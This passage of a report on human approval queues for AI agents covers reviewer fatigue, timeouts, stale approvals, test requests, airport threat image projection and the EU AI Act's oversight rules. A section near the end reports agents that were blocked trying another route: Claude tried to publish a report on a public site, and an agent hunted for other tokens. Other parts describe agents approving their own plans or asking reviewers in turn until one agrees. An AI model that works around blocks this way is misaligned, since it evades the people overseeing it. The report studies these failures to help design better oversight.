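| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Asking about everything was worse than asking about roughly two-thirds. Turan states that this follows from the assumed curve and is not a finding about real people. Under that curve, a fresh reviewer optimistically never makes a mistake, and rest does nothing to restore a tired one. An attacker could exploit reviewer fatigue by sending a flood of harmless requests before a harmful one.

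Anthropic's experiment suggests that reviewers' real catch rate may start at about 17%, instead of 100%, and fall to about 5%. Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, ten of them dangerous, and a guard picks out 20 that include eight of the ten. If people review only those 20 and catch 17% of the dangerous ones, they stop 1.4 on average. If they review all 100, and their catch rate is 17% for the first 50 and 5% after that, they stop 1.1. Reviewing fewer actions still stops more dangerous ones, but about nine of the ten go ahead either way. On these figures, getting people to catch the dangerous actions they see matters much more than choosing the right number of requests.

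### Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi's remedy, and the delay it causes

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the harm outlasts fatigue because "oversight degrades the overseer". An operator who only approves an agent's work stops practising it, and gradually loses the knowledge needed to spot a mistake. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the underlying argument in 1983, when she pointed out that automation leaves people to handle the rare, difficult cases while taking away the routine work that kept them skilled. An engineer who hasn't moved a database by hand for two years will be a poor judge of an agent's plan to move one.

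Companies may train agents on whether people approve their proposals, which would add a danger beyond operator fatigue. If operators approve whatever reads smoothly, training will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, making careless approval even easier.

This is a position paper with no new experiments. Much of its evidence concerns other activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot, or comes from people's accounts of their own decline. Operators could plausibly lose skill through disuse, but how fast this happens and how much it affects their approvals are open questions.

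Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add deliberate friction to approvals. An operator might write down their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" The software could group related actions so that the operator reviews one complete change instead of 20 fragments. Employers would add breaks, rotate people between tasks, and have them regularly do the work without AI. They would also drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny, make sure that whoever approves an action doesn't gain from it, and plant known errors to see whether reviewers notice. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers this way is a form of workplace surveillance. Reviewers may also start trying to score well instead of checking carefully.

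They answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent needs authority to act. They accept that better explanations and logs would help, but note that people often don't read them and can trust them too much. They also point out that training agents to behave better relies on human ratings, which are worse when reviewers are tired.

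A more practical objection is delay, which is serious in a busy queue. For the single operator at 90% utilisation, adding one minute of friction to each ten-minute request raises utilisation to 99% and the mean wait from 90 minutes to 18 hours. The deployment approval would arrive the next day. At 50% utilisation, the extra minute raises the mean wait only from 10 minutes to about 13.

A team can avoid most of this delay by requiring extra steps only where a mistake would be serious. If one request in ten gets the extra minute, the busy operator's mean wait rises from 90 minutes to about 100. Rotating reviewers also slows approvals, because the new reviewer knows less about the system. And the extra steps can become routine. An operator who has to type a reason for each approval may well start pasting in the same one within a week.

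### The Cigna claims reviews

A person may fail to check because of fatigue, or because their employer has designed the work so that they don't have to. Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, has been accused of the latter. In many states, a company doctor must review a claim before the insurer can refuse it on medical grounds. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023), in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, reported that a Cigna system let its doctors refuse claims on these grounds without opening the patient's file. "We literally click and submit," a former company doctor said. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

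At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours of doctors' time. One doctor refused about 60,000 claims in a month. Even if she had spent 160 working hours on nothing else, she would have had less than ten seconds for each.

The doctors here were approving refusals, so a high refusal rate can be as misleading as a high approval rate. A department that turns down thousands of claims may look strict without having read any of them. An operator queue could fail the same way if a busy operator cleared it by selecting every old request and clicking "Refuse".

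Cigna rejects this account. It says the process, PxDx, is an "industry-standard review" like those its competitors and the government's Medicare agency have used for years, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*. In court, it called the article "misleading and inflammatory" and said the lawsuits that followed were based on a misunderstanding of how PxDx works and when the company uses it, as InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports. Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke federal law on employee benefits.

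In the main case, in a federal court in California, the plaintiffs accuse Cigna of using PxDx to refuse thousands of insurance claims "en masse without meaningful medical review" (*Joint Scheduling Report*, 2025). In March 2025, the judge dismissed one federal claim for all the plaintiffs and some other claims for three of them. By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the two sides had agreed to question its witnesses jointly with a similar case in Connecticut (*Joint Stipulation*, 2026). On 30 October 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to let them sue on behalf of three million people (Hoff, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, 2026). The case hasn't gone to trial, so the allegation remains unproven.

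Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients' Cases Too Quickly*, report that the company tracked the minutes its doctors spent on decisions. Debby Day, a former Cigna doctor, said her bosses warned her in 2020 to work faster or risk losing her job. She had been finding errors in the files that nurses prepared for her. In one, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn baby, who needed an assessment for epilepsy. Day's correction almost certainly prevented a refusal.

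This is one employee's account, and it concerns reviews in which a doctor did look at the case. But the incentive would affect an operator the same way. If the dashboard shows only requests closed per hour, an operator who stops to compare build numbers looks slow, and the mistakes they prevent don't appear anywhere. A queue's owners can spot approvals that were too fast for the operator to have read the request by comparing how long it was open on the screen with how long it takes to read. That catches someone who approves a page of evidence in two seconds, but not someone who leaves the page open without reading it.

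### When the operator does the work with their own access

All these studies concern people who approve or refuse something. In the DNS request, the operator logs in and makes the change. None of the experiments tested that situation, so what follows is inference.

Doing the work could make the operator more careful. Maria has to open the DNS account, find the record and see its current value before she changes it, and she may notice that something is wrong. She doesn't get that chance if she only clicks an approval button. Some developers seem to want this control. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues preferred to carry out a justified deletion himself instead of letting the agent do it, and another said the same about changes to system settings.

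But Maria can copy a value correctly without checking that it is the right one. If the agent supplies the wrong address, she can follow the instructions, confirm that the record matches the request, and still send customers' orders to the wrong machine. The software's lookup wouldn't catch the error, because it compares the record with what she entered. And if the request contains a command to paste into a terminal, she can run it about as quickly as she could click "Approve".

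An action request can also do more damage than an approval. The company withheld DNS access from the agent so that a faulty or manipulated agent couldn't change the records. When Maria follows the agent's instructions, she makes the change with her own account, which can probably do much more than the step requires. A rule that would have stopped the agent doesn't apply to her, because she is an authorised engineer. The same happens when a user runs a command by hand because auto mode never approves it. The log of Maria's change will show her name, and nothing will connect the change to an agent unless somebody records the request's number.

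It can also be unclear who is responsible for checking. Maria may assume that the agent verified the address because it did the migration, while the agent's designers assume that she will catch any mistake because she has access.

She should get the important fact from somewhere other than the request. For example, she could look up the new database's address in the hosting company's console and compare it with the agent's value before entering it. This would add only a minute or two to a 42-minute job, and she would be checking whether the agent's value is right, not just whether she typed it correctly. She could also use an account that can edit only that record, so that a bad instruction can't affect anything else. If she doesn't understand what a command would do, she should refuse to run it and ask for an explanation, because nobody else will check it before it runs.

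## How the answer gets back, and what the agent does meanwhile

While an operator reads a deployment request, the agent that filed it has to wait or find other work. By the time an answer comes, the agent may have shut down or the code may have changed. If the code has changed, even a careful approval can lead to the wrong deployment.

### Stopping, working ahead and withdrawing

The simplest choice is for the agent to stop, but only at a point where the system can stay as it is for days. If the agent also stopped the program that copies new orders to the new database, the two databases would no longer match.

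The agent can usually carry on with work that doesn't depend on the answer. In the database move, several steps can go ahead before anyone approves the deployment:

| Step | Before the approval | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Copy new orders to the new database | Continue | The old database stays in use, and the copy stays up to date |
| Test build 7f3c on staging at full peak traffic | Continue | The request admits that this test is missing |
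| Fix a small fault in the code | Only in a separate copy | A new build would need a new approval |
| File the DNS request | Yes, marked "not before version 4.12 is running" | Operators can plan for it, but version 4.11 can't read the new database |
| Deploy to production | Wait | This is the step that needs approval |
| Delete the old database | Wait until well after the DNS change | Nobody could undo it |

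The agent can also prepare a reversible version of the blocked step. If policy allows, it could install build 7f3c on a spare server that receives no customer traffic. It would then only have to send traffic there if the operator approves, or remove the server if the operator refuses.

Working ahead can waste operators' time, though. If the agent files five more requests that matter only if the deployment goes ahead, operators may spend 50 minutes on them before the deployment is refused.

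Some questions don't need to hold up the agent's work. HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight* describes how an industrial agent can ask a person to check its analysis and carry on without waiting for the reply. The platform stores the answer, and the agent uses it in later rounds of work.

The agent should withdraw a request if it no longer needs the answer or learns that the request is wrong. For example, if build 7f3c fails the test at peak traffic, the operator may be reading evidence that no longer holds, so the agent should withdraw the request at once and file a new one after fixing the code. LangChain likewise advises developers to submit a changed request as a new job instead of rewriting the original when the agent resumes.

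### When nobody answers in time

If nobody answers by the deadline, the software can refuse the action, let it proceed or ask someone else. Products differ in which of these they do and how long they wait. The table draws on documentation including Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback* (for the coding agent Jules), an older edition of GitHub's *Reviewing deployments*, and CircleCI's *Time-Limit for Approval/Hold Job*. The Cursor entry comes from a reply in the forum thread *Don't skip plan mode if I don't respond fast enough*, and the Airflow entry comes from a guide by Astronomer, which sells a hosted version of Airflow.

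| Product | Time limit | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor, when its agent asks to change mode | 15 seconds | The agent receives a rejection |
| HiveMQ | 5 minutes, unless the team changes it | The action goes ahead |
| Jules | A timer of unstated length | The agent approves its own plan and starts work |
| Airflow, general requests | None, unless the developer sets one | The task takes a preset answer and succeeds, or fails if there is none |
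| AWS, deployment pipelines | 7 days | The approval step fails |
| GitHub, deployments | 30 days | The job fails |
| CircleCI | 90 days | The job stays on hold, but nobody can approve it any more |

Proceeding without an answer suits actions that a team can undo before anyone relies on the result. HiveMQ suggests asking how long it would take to restore the previous state, and whether anything outside the platform will act on the result before then. An agent can safely add detail to its logs without an answer and leave a note. With the deployment, however, customers may lose orders during the five minutes it takes to restore version 4.11. Refusal is the better default there and for anything irreversible. Besanson's SARC design also defaults to refusal.

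If a request has a short time limit and the agent may proceed when it expires, the request is little more than a notice. In the earlier model of one operator with ten-minute requests, 86% of requests would still be unopened after five minutes if the operator were busy 90% of the time, and 39% if the operator were busy half the time. HiveMQ says its strictest setting never runs an action without approval, but it also tells teams using that setting to choose "reject" as the fallback themselves, and the general fallback is "continue". A team should let a harmless test request expire to see what its agents do.

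A default refusal can block a precaution. The Cursor user had asked the agent to plan before it changed anything, then switched to another window. The agent's request to enter planning mode expired, and Cursor told the agent that the user had rejected it. A separate "expired" state would have avoided giving the agent this false information. Airflow's preset answers carry a similar risk, so developers should make sure that later steps can distinguish a default from a person's decision.

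If leaving a request unanswered could do harm, the queue should send it to someone else before the deadline. In one of HiveMQ's examples, an agent asks to stop a production line because its output has failed quality checks. If nobody answers within ten minutes, the software rejects the request and the line keeps running. The queue should alert a deputy to such a request after two or three minutes.

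The software can also ask another AI. Google added a second agent to Jules that reviews plans when no person will. Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) reports 9.5% fewer failed tasks but doesn't explain how this was measured. A plan can also complete the task and still do something the user would have refused.

The queue, not the agent, should choose who to ask next, and a refusal should end the search. If three operators would each wrongly approve a bad request one time in ten, an agent that asked them in turn until one agreed would get it approved 27% of the time. Automatic retries can have a similar effect. In Apache Airflow, a reviewer's rejection makes the task fail. If the team has set failed tasks to retry, the agent produces new output and the review starts again without the reviewer's earlier comments.

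### Approved at noon, deployed at two

A stale answer is an approval or result that arrives, or that the agent uses, after the facts behind it have changed. Suppose the deployment could take place at any hour, and the agent had asked only to "deploy the latest version of the orders service":

1. At 12:00, Maria reads the test results for build 7f3c and approves the request.
2. At 13:00, a colleague changes how the service calculates discounts. The new build, 9d04, is now the latest version.
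3. At 14:00, the agent resumes, finds the approval and deploys the latest version.

Customers are now using code that Maria never saw, and the log says she approved it. Everyone followed the rules.

The first remedy is to tie the approval to a fingerprint of the exact action. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string calculated from data, and in practice any change to the data changes the string. The fingerprint should cover the build, the settings, the list of servers and the contents of any script. If it covered only the command that starts a script, someone could change the script after the approval and the fingerprint would still match. The deployment system should compare the fingerprints before it runs the action, because an agent checking its own approvals could skip the check.

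Terraform, HashiCorp's tool for setting up servers and networks from written descriptions, uses saved plans for this. HashiCorp's *Running Terraform in automation* explains that one command writes the proposed changes to a file, a person reviews them, and another command makes the changes in that file. The file also identifies which record of the infrastructure Terraform used to make the plan. According to a reply in the forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, each new record in a series gets a higher number. If the latest number differs from the one in the plan, Terraform won't run the plan.

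The check may reject a plan when nothing important has changed, according to a reply in *Showing what has changed on stale plan*. It can also miss changes made by hand, because they create no new record. Maria could edit a DNS record in the provider's console, for example, without making a pending plan stale. Terraform doesn't check that anyone reviewed the plan. It treats passing the file to the second command as the approval, according to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*. An agent that can run this command can therefore approve its own plan, unless the surrounding system blocks the command until a person has answered.

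Applying one plan also makes every other plan based on the same record stale, so HashiCorp recommends allowing only one plan at a time. If an operator spent ten minutes reviewing each of ten plans and then applied the first, the 90 minutes spent on the other nine would be wasted.

GitHub offers similar protection for pull requests, but teams have to switch it on. According to *About protected branches*, GitHub records the exact changes a reviewer approved and cancels the approval if they later differ, perhaps because someone has added code. OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, recommends the setting in *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved*, because an attacker could otherwise insert dangerous code just before the merge. Administrators are exempt from such rules by default, so an agent that works through an administrator's account may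 be exempt too.

Airflow applies the same principle to comments. It saves a fingerprint of the output the reviewer read. If a retry produces different output, Airflow sends the reviewer a new request and drops any comments on later versions.

A fingerprint can't detect changes outside the action. Build 7f3c may be unchanged at two o'clock, but another team may have started repairing the network, or the program that copies orders may have stopped. The second remedy is therefore to recheck the important facts just before execution. LangChain recommends rechecking prices, stock levels and policies after a long pause.

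The third remedy, expiry, limits the damage from changes that nobody thought to check. Suppose something relevant changes at random, once every four hours on average. An approval would then have a 78% chance of still being sound after one hour, 61% after two and only 14% after eight. The three remedies fit into one short procedure:

```
before deploying:
    lock the approval
    stop if it has expired or the agent has already used it
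    stop if fingerprint(action) != approval.fingerprint
    stop if any of the listed facts has changed
    mark the approval as used
    deploy
```

Marking the approval as used keeps the agent from deploying build 7f3c again after someone has rolled it back.

When an approval goes stale, an operator has to review the request again. Repeating one ten-minute review in ten adds as much work as an extra minute on every request. At 90% utilisation, that would raise the mean wait to 16.5 hours, and by then the evidence in many other requests would also be out of date. The queue can avoid most of this by showing operators what has changed since they approved the request, which cuts the second review to one minute.

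### When "done" isn't done

At 14:00, Maria changes the DNS record and marks the request as done. The record is correct, but other machines may keep using the old address because they store DNS answers for a set time, which can range from a minute to a day. If the agent stops copying orders and shuts down the old database, orders from those machines will fail.

The agent should therefore check in three places:

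1. It asks the DNS provider's own server for the record. This shows whether Maria published the change or only saved a draft.
2. It looks up the name from each production server. This shows whether the old stored answers have expired.
3. It counts connections to the old database, because some programs keep a connection open and never look up the address again. Copying should go on until there have been none for, say, an hour.

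If the first check fails, the agent should send Maria a new request that links to the old one. If only the second or third fails, it may just need to wait.

Approving a deployment doesn't always start it. On GitHub, an approved deployment proceeds automatically once any other conditions are met. On GitLab, somebody must still start the job, according to GitLab's *Deployment approvals*. An agent that expected GitLab to behave like GitHub would wait for a deployment that nobody had started. LangChain's advice to look up an outside job when a run resumes applies here too, because the message that wakes the agent shows only that the operator has come back.

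### Answers to agents that have gone or forgotten

An answer is useless if the agent can't continue from where it stopped. CircleCI gives people up to 90 days to approve a job, but after 15 days it deletes saved files that later jobs may need. If an operator approves on day 20, the approval succeeds, but any later job that needs those files fails. The queue shouldn't accept an answer once the agent's saved work is gone.

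If the operating system tells Claude Code to shut down while a permission prompt is waiting, the prompt stays unanswered and the agent continues its turn when the user resumes the session, according to Anthropic. If a program instead closes the session through Anthropic's developer kit, Claude Code cancels the prompt.

In other cases, the agent that receives the answer is running but has no memory of the request or of its state when it asked. LangGraph looks up saved work by thread ID, so an agent started with a new ID has none. DataRobot, which sells a platform for agents, warns that the same thing happens if developers create a new memory store for every message.

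The answer should make sense even to an agent that has lost its history. For the DNS request, the queue could send this:

> Request 4127, the DNS change for the orders database, is done. Maria published the new address at 14:00. You filed the request at 09:00, after version 4.12 had run for a day. Check the record from all six servers. Keep copying orders until the old database has had no connections for an hour. Do not delete the old database.

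If no agent can receive the message, the queue can start a new agent with the stored request and answer, or send both to the person responsible for the migration.

An agent can also apply an answer to the wrong question. If an agent asks several questions in one step, LangGraph matches the answers to the questions by position. Suppose an operator agrees to notify customers, but a changed setting makes the agent skip that question when it resumes. The "yes" could then go to the next question, such as whether to deploy. LangChain therefore tells developers not to skip or reorder questions within a step.

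### Resuming without repeating work

When LangGraph repeats an interrupted step, it can duplicate other actions as well as requests. An agent that started copying the data and then asked for approval in the same step would start a second copy after the answer. A developer in the forum thread *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume* looked for a way to detect a resumed run, but found only a flag that was internal to LangGraph and also switched on when the software retried a failed step.

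LangChain recommends putting each action with outside effects in a separate task, so that a resumed run reads the saved result instead of acting again. Airflow can similarly replay an agent's tool calls from a saved journal, but a retry without the journal repeats them all. A crash between an action and its save can still cause a repeat, which an idempotency key helps prevent.

An agent can rely on saved results to know which actions it has taken, but saved facts may no longer be true. It should use its journal to tell whether it has already copied the data, but it should check again whether the copy is up to date.

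### When a blocked agent tries another route

When agents hit an obstacle, they sometimes look for another way to reach the same goal. In August 2026, Anthropic described a case inside the company in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do. The agent in Anthropic's earlier engineering post did much the same when it searched for other tokens after a login error.

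These are a company's selected examples of its own safeguard working, so they don't show how often agents do this. In both, a technical failure blocked the agent and it wasn't waiting for a person, so we don't know whether slow queues make such workarounds more common. It seems plausible, because an unanswered request, like a failed upload, leaves the agent with an unfinished goal, and the wait gives it more time to look for alternatives.

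In the database move, the agent could write the new database's address directly into the settings of the next version of the orders service. The tests would pass, and an operator approving that version might not notice the address. But other services would still use the DNS record, which points to the old database, and the company could end up with orders in both databases.

Withholding access prevents some workarounds, but the agent needs to edit settings to do its job. The rule should therefore cover the result as well as the command. While the DNS request is waiting, any other way of moving customers to the new database should need the same approval. According to Anthropic's October 2026 update, auto mode blocks risky actions "while Claude looks for another route". That is useful if the new route is safer, but software or a person has to check each new route.

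The agent also needs an acceptable way to leave the task unfinished. If the scheduler counts "waiting for an operator" as a failure and starts another attempt, the new agent will face the same obstacle and may have no record of the request. Waiting should be a normal state that doesn't lower the agent's score or trigger a retry.

The queue should also attach a record of any blocked detour to the request, so the operator knows about it before answering. It should alert the queue's maintainer too, since several detours around the same step may mean people are taking too long to answer. It shouldn't move the request up the list automatically, because agents would then get faster answers by trying to get around the queue.

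## How to test an operator queue, and what the law asks of it

A queue's dashboard can look normal even when requests are being lost or operators are approving them without reading them. To detect these failures, a team has to compare its request count with an independent record and give operators test requests whose right answers it already knows.

### Counting requests

If the no-loss rule holds, then

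requests filed = requests in a final state + requests still open

Here "still open" includes requests that an operator has claimed, that the software is holding, or whose answer hasn't reached the agent. The number filed has to come from outside the queue, ideally from the agents' logs, because the queue's own totals would still balance if a request never arrived.

Suppose a team checks every request its agents filed in one week:

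| Record | Count |
|---|---|
| Attempts to file, from the agents' logs | 215 |
| Retries that reused an idempotency key | 12 |
| Different requests filed (215 − 12) | 203 |
| Done | 161 |
| Refused | 14 |
| Withdrawn | 8 |
| Expired | 7 |
| Still open | 12 |
| Total in the queue | 202 |
| Missing (203 − 202) | 1 |

The queue's own records balance, because the 190 requests in final states and the 12 open ones account for all 202 rows. To find the missing request, the team compares the keys in the logs with the keys in the queue and finds that `db-move-17/dns-change/v1` has no row. The agent tried to file this DNS request at 16:52 on Friday, but the connection failed and a bug made the agent record the request as sent. The agent has been waiting since then for an engineer to act, but no engineer knows about the request.

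Comparing totals isn't enough, because errors can cancel out. If another agent had retried a request under a new key, the queue would hold an extra row and both totals would be 203. The team should also check that each outcome in the queue appears in the log of the agent that asked. A row that matches no log entry may be a duplicate or a forgery. A request filed seconds before the count may not have reached the queue yet, so the software should check again after a few minutes before it alerts anyone.

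This comparison can't detect requests that an agent should have filed but didn't. Reviewing blocked actions can catch some of them. Whenever software stops a deployment, the agent's log should show that it filed a request, found a permitted alternative or gave up the task.

The team should also track the age of the oldest open request, because the average wait on a dashboard often covers only requests that operators have finished. If 190 finished requests took 90 minutes on average and another has sat unopened for three weeks, the average is still 90 minutes, but the oldest open request is 21 days old. Letting old requests expire would keep that age low, so the team should track the share that expires too.

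### Decision times, changes and second reviews

Decision times give a first hint of whether operators read the requests. The complete deployment request is about 270 words long, which takes over a minute to read at an ordinary 240 words a minute. A pattern over many requests is better evidence than one quick approval, which may just mean the operator knows the system well. If Tom typically takes 9 seconds on requests under 50 words and 10 seconds on those over 250, he almost certainly isn't reading the long ones.

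Changing a request without reading it is harder than approving it unread. An operator who moves a deployment to a quieter hour, or limits it to two servers at first, has probably understood what it would do. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB calls for evidence on where reviewers catch material problems, change the proposed action or only add delay. He adds that a company may still need a checkpoint for audit even if reviewers rarely intervene. A queue can collect this evidence by recording what each edit or refusal changed and, later, whether it mattered. A low rate of edits can mean that operators aren't reading the requests, but it can also mean that the agents write good ones.

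In a second review, another operator judges a random sample of requests without seeing the first decision. This works well for finding vague requests and evidence that nobody opened, but poorly for finding rare harm. If one approved request in 1,000 is harmful, a sample of 100 has only about a 10% chance of including one, so the sample should include a larger share of deployments and irreversible actions. Second reviews also lengthen waits. If two operators, each busy 90% of the time, had to repeat 5% of each other's reviews, each would be busy 94.5% of the time and the mean wait would rise from 90 minutes to about 170.

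### Inserting test requests

These records don't show how often operators miss a harmful request. To measure that, the team has to write some harmful requests itself, as Anthropic did in its experiment with professional testers. A test request might be to deploy build 9d04, but with the test results for build 7f3c attached. The queue shows it among the real requests, records the operator's answer and blocks the action even if the operator approves it.

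The deployment system should refuse any request on a separate list of tests, whatever the operator answered, and this block has to work even if everything else goes wrong. The team also needs the list when it reconciles the queue, because no agent filed the test requests. Action requests are harder to test safely. If a test asks Maria to enter a wrong address in the live DNS account, no software can stop her from making the mistake, so the test has to use a dummy record or interrupt her before she opens the account.

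A perfect score on a few tests proves less than it seems to. If an operator misses a share m of bad requests, the chance of catching all of n tests is (1 − m)ⁿ. An operator who misses 10% would still catch 30 out of 30 about 4% of the time. The highest miss rate that a perfect score leaves possible at 95% confidence is

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

| Tests | Misses | Highest miss rate still possible at 95% confidence |
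|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 30 | 1 | 14.9% |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |

Showing a miss rate below 1% takes 299 tests without a miss. If the operator misses one, it takes 473.

An operator can take most of a year to see 300 tests. At 5.4 real requests an hour, an operator handles about 43 in an eight-hour day. If 3% of the requests on the screen are tests, the operator gets 1.3 tests a day, and 300 take about 225 working days. The tests also raise the mean wait from 90 minutes to nearly 130. Five operators together could finish 300 tests in nine weeks, but the result would be an average for the team. If one of them missed 5% of the tests and the others missed none, the team's miss rate would be 1%.

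The calculation assumes that the tests are as hard to spot as real faults. An operator who refuses everything would pass every test, so the team has to count refusals of harmless requests too.

### Projected threats at airports

Airports have long tested their security staff in this way, with a technique called threat image projection. The X-ray machine adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the images of 1–4% of real bags. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button and learns at once whether the machine inserted it. If it did, the screener examines the bag again without the added picture. The insertions measure performance and make threats less rare on the screen, which should reduce misses. EU rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold.

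Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million insertions seen by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They first calculated how many insertions it takes to tell strong screeners from weak ones. They measured this using reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than chance. Psychologists usually want a reliability of at least 0.7 for a first indication, and 0.8 if the score has consequences for the person.

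On average, a reliability of 0.7 took 125 insertions per screener, 0.8 took 214 and 0.9 took 481. These numbers grew over the four years because scores rose so close to the maximum that they barely differed between screeners. In the last half-year, a reliability of 0.9 would have taken 728 insertions, more than any screener saw. Scores may have risen because the screeners got better at the job or because they learned to recognise the pictures.

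Buser and colleagues then compared the scores with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which someone tried to carry a real prohibited item through the checkpoint. Screeners caught 79% of these items. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 46% higher odds of catching an item, which would raise a screener's catch rate from 79% to about 85%. The scores predict performance with real objects but overstate it, because screeners caught a larger share of the projected items than of the real ones. The researchers warn against expecting someone who scores 90% to find 90% of actual threats. They cite earlier work in which screeners judged about a third of the projected images unrealistic. The airport's data also lacked a usable count of false alarms.

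Operators could show the same gap between tests and real requests. At 1.3 tests a day, an operator would see about 160 in half a year. By the airport's average figures, that is enough for a first indication of one person's performance but too few to justify retraining or disciplining them, although operators may differ from each other more or less than screeners do. Test requests also stop working sooner than pictures of knives, because a mismatched build number will fool hardly anyone the second time. The airport had about 1,000 images for each type of machine and replaced at least a tenth every year. A language model could draft new tests, but a person would have to check that each one contains a real fault.

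The tests can cause mistakes. Screeners may assume that a bag is safe once the machine shows that it inserted nothing. Similarly, an operator may mistake a real dangerous request for a test, refuse it and tell nobody. The queue should therefore show operators right after each decision whether the request was a test, and alert someone when a dangerous request was real.

### Rating an agent by how people review it

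If the tests show that operators approve almost anything, a company can no longer claim that people control the agent. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* that the agent's official description should change to match. Their working draft comes largely from MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks, and Hsu is a former acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks.

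A profile is a testable claim about one agent as one institution has set it up. It states how autonomous the agent is, where it works, which actions it may take and what contains it. Autonomy runs from T0, where the agent can only read and suggest, to T4, where it acts without approval within software-enforced limits. At T2, a person approves every material action and sees exactly what it will affect. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard.

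An agent qualifies for T2 only if the approval log shows that people review its requests by taking time over them and sometimes editing or refusing them. If reviewers consistently approve by reflex, the agent counts as T3, even though its settings still require approval for everything. Hsu and colleagues would also use inserted test requests and second reviews as evidence. If the deployment agent's operators approved everything within seconds, a bank that allows only T2 agents near its production systems would have to restore real review or decide openly to accept more autonomy.

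Under the proposal, a company can't get credit for an empty approval step just by switching it on. But classifying the agent as T3 may still be too generous. At T3 a person is supposed to take over when the agent asks, and someone who approves by reflex may not do that well either. In practice the agent may be closer to T4, but without the tested safe state that T4 requires. Hsu and colleagues themselves observe that a well-built T4 system may be safer than a T3 system whose human fallback is unreliable.

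The draft also leaves open the most important numbers for T2: the minimum decision time, edit rate and catch rate. It lists as a research question whether tests of complacent reviewers predict how people handle unusual cases in real work. Its two sample profiles are valid for at most a month. One operator would see about 28 tests in that time, so even an operator who caught every one could still have a true miss rate of 10%. A monthly profile would have to pool results from several operators or include results from earlier months.

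Companies have a reason to prefer the lower rating and could get it by making the tests easy. The draft provides for an independent assessor at its highest level of assurance, but even that assessor needs the company's own approval logs. Hsu and colleagues also want protection for operators, because an employer could use the same measurements to punish them.

### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

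The EU AI Act already requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers, the companies that supply such systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must be in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

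- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much, known as automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- stop it in a safe state

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

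Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, according to Compliance Kit's practitioner's guide, *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*. The guide's summary omits "the necessary support", which the text adopted in 2024 also requires.

Neither duty applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026, partly because the technical standards companies need for compliance were late. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I. Annex III includes employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according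 to the National Law Review, and its original date was 2 August 2026. Annex I covers products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices. The amended *Article 113* postpones the whole block of rules containing both articles.

An agent that moves an online shop's database is unlikely to count as high-risk. An agent that does similar work for an electricity grid might, but only if it is a "safety component". The Omnibus narrows that term to systems intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, and excludes those intended solely for purposes such as automation or efficiency. An agent able to cause a blackout could therefore fall outside the category if its provider intended it only to save staff time. The Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

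Anyone who provides or deploys an AI system also has a weaker duty to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. Those measures could include training operators on approval fatigue, but the duty doesn't cover testing whether the training worked. Article 14 has a similar gap, since a reviewer can be well aware of automation bias and still approve the wrong build. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. An operator's workload is part of that context, and the deployer usually controls it.

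### Meaningful human involvement

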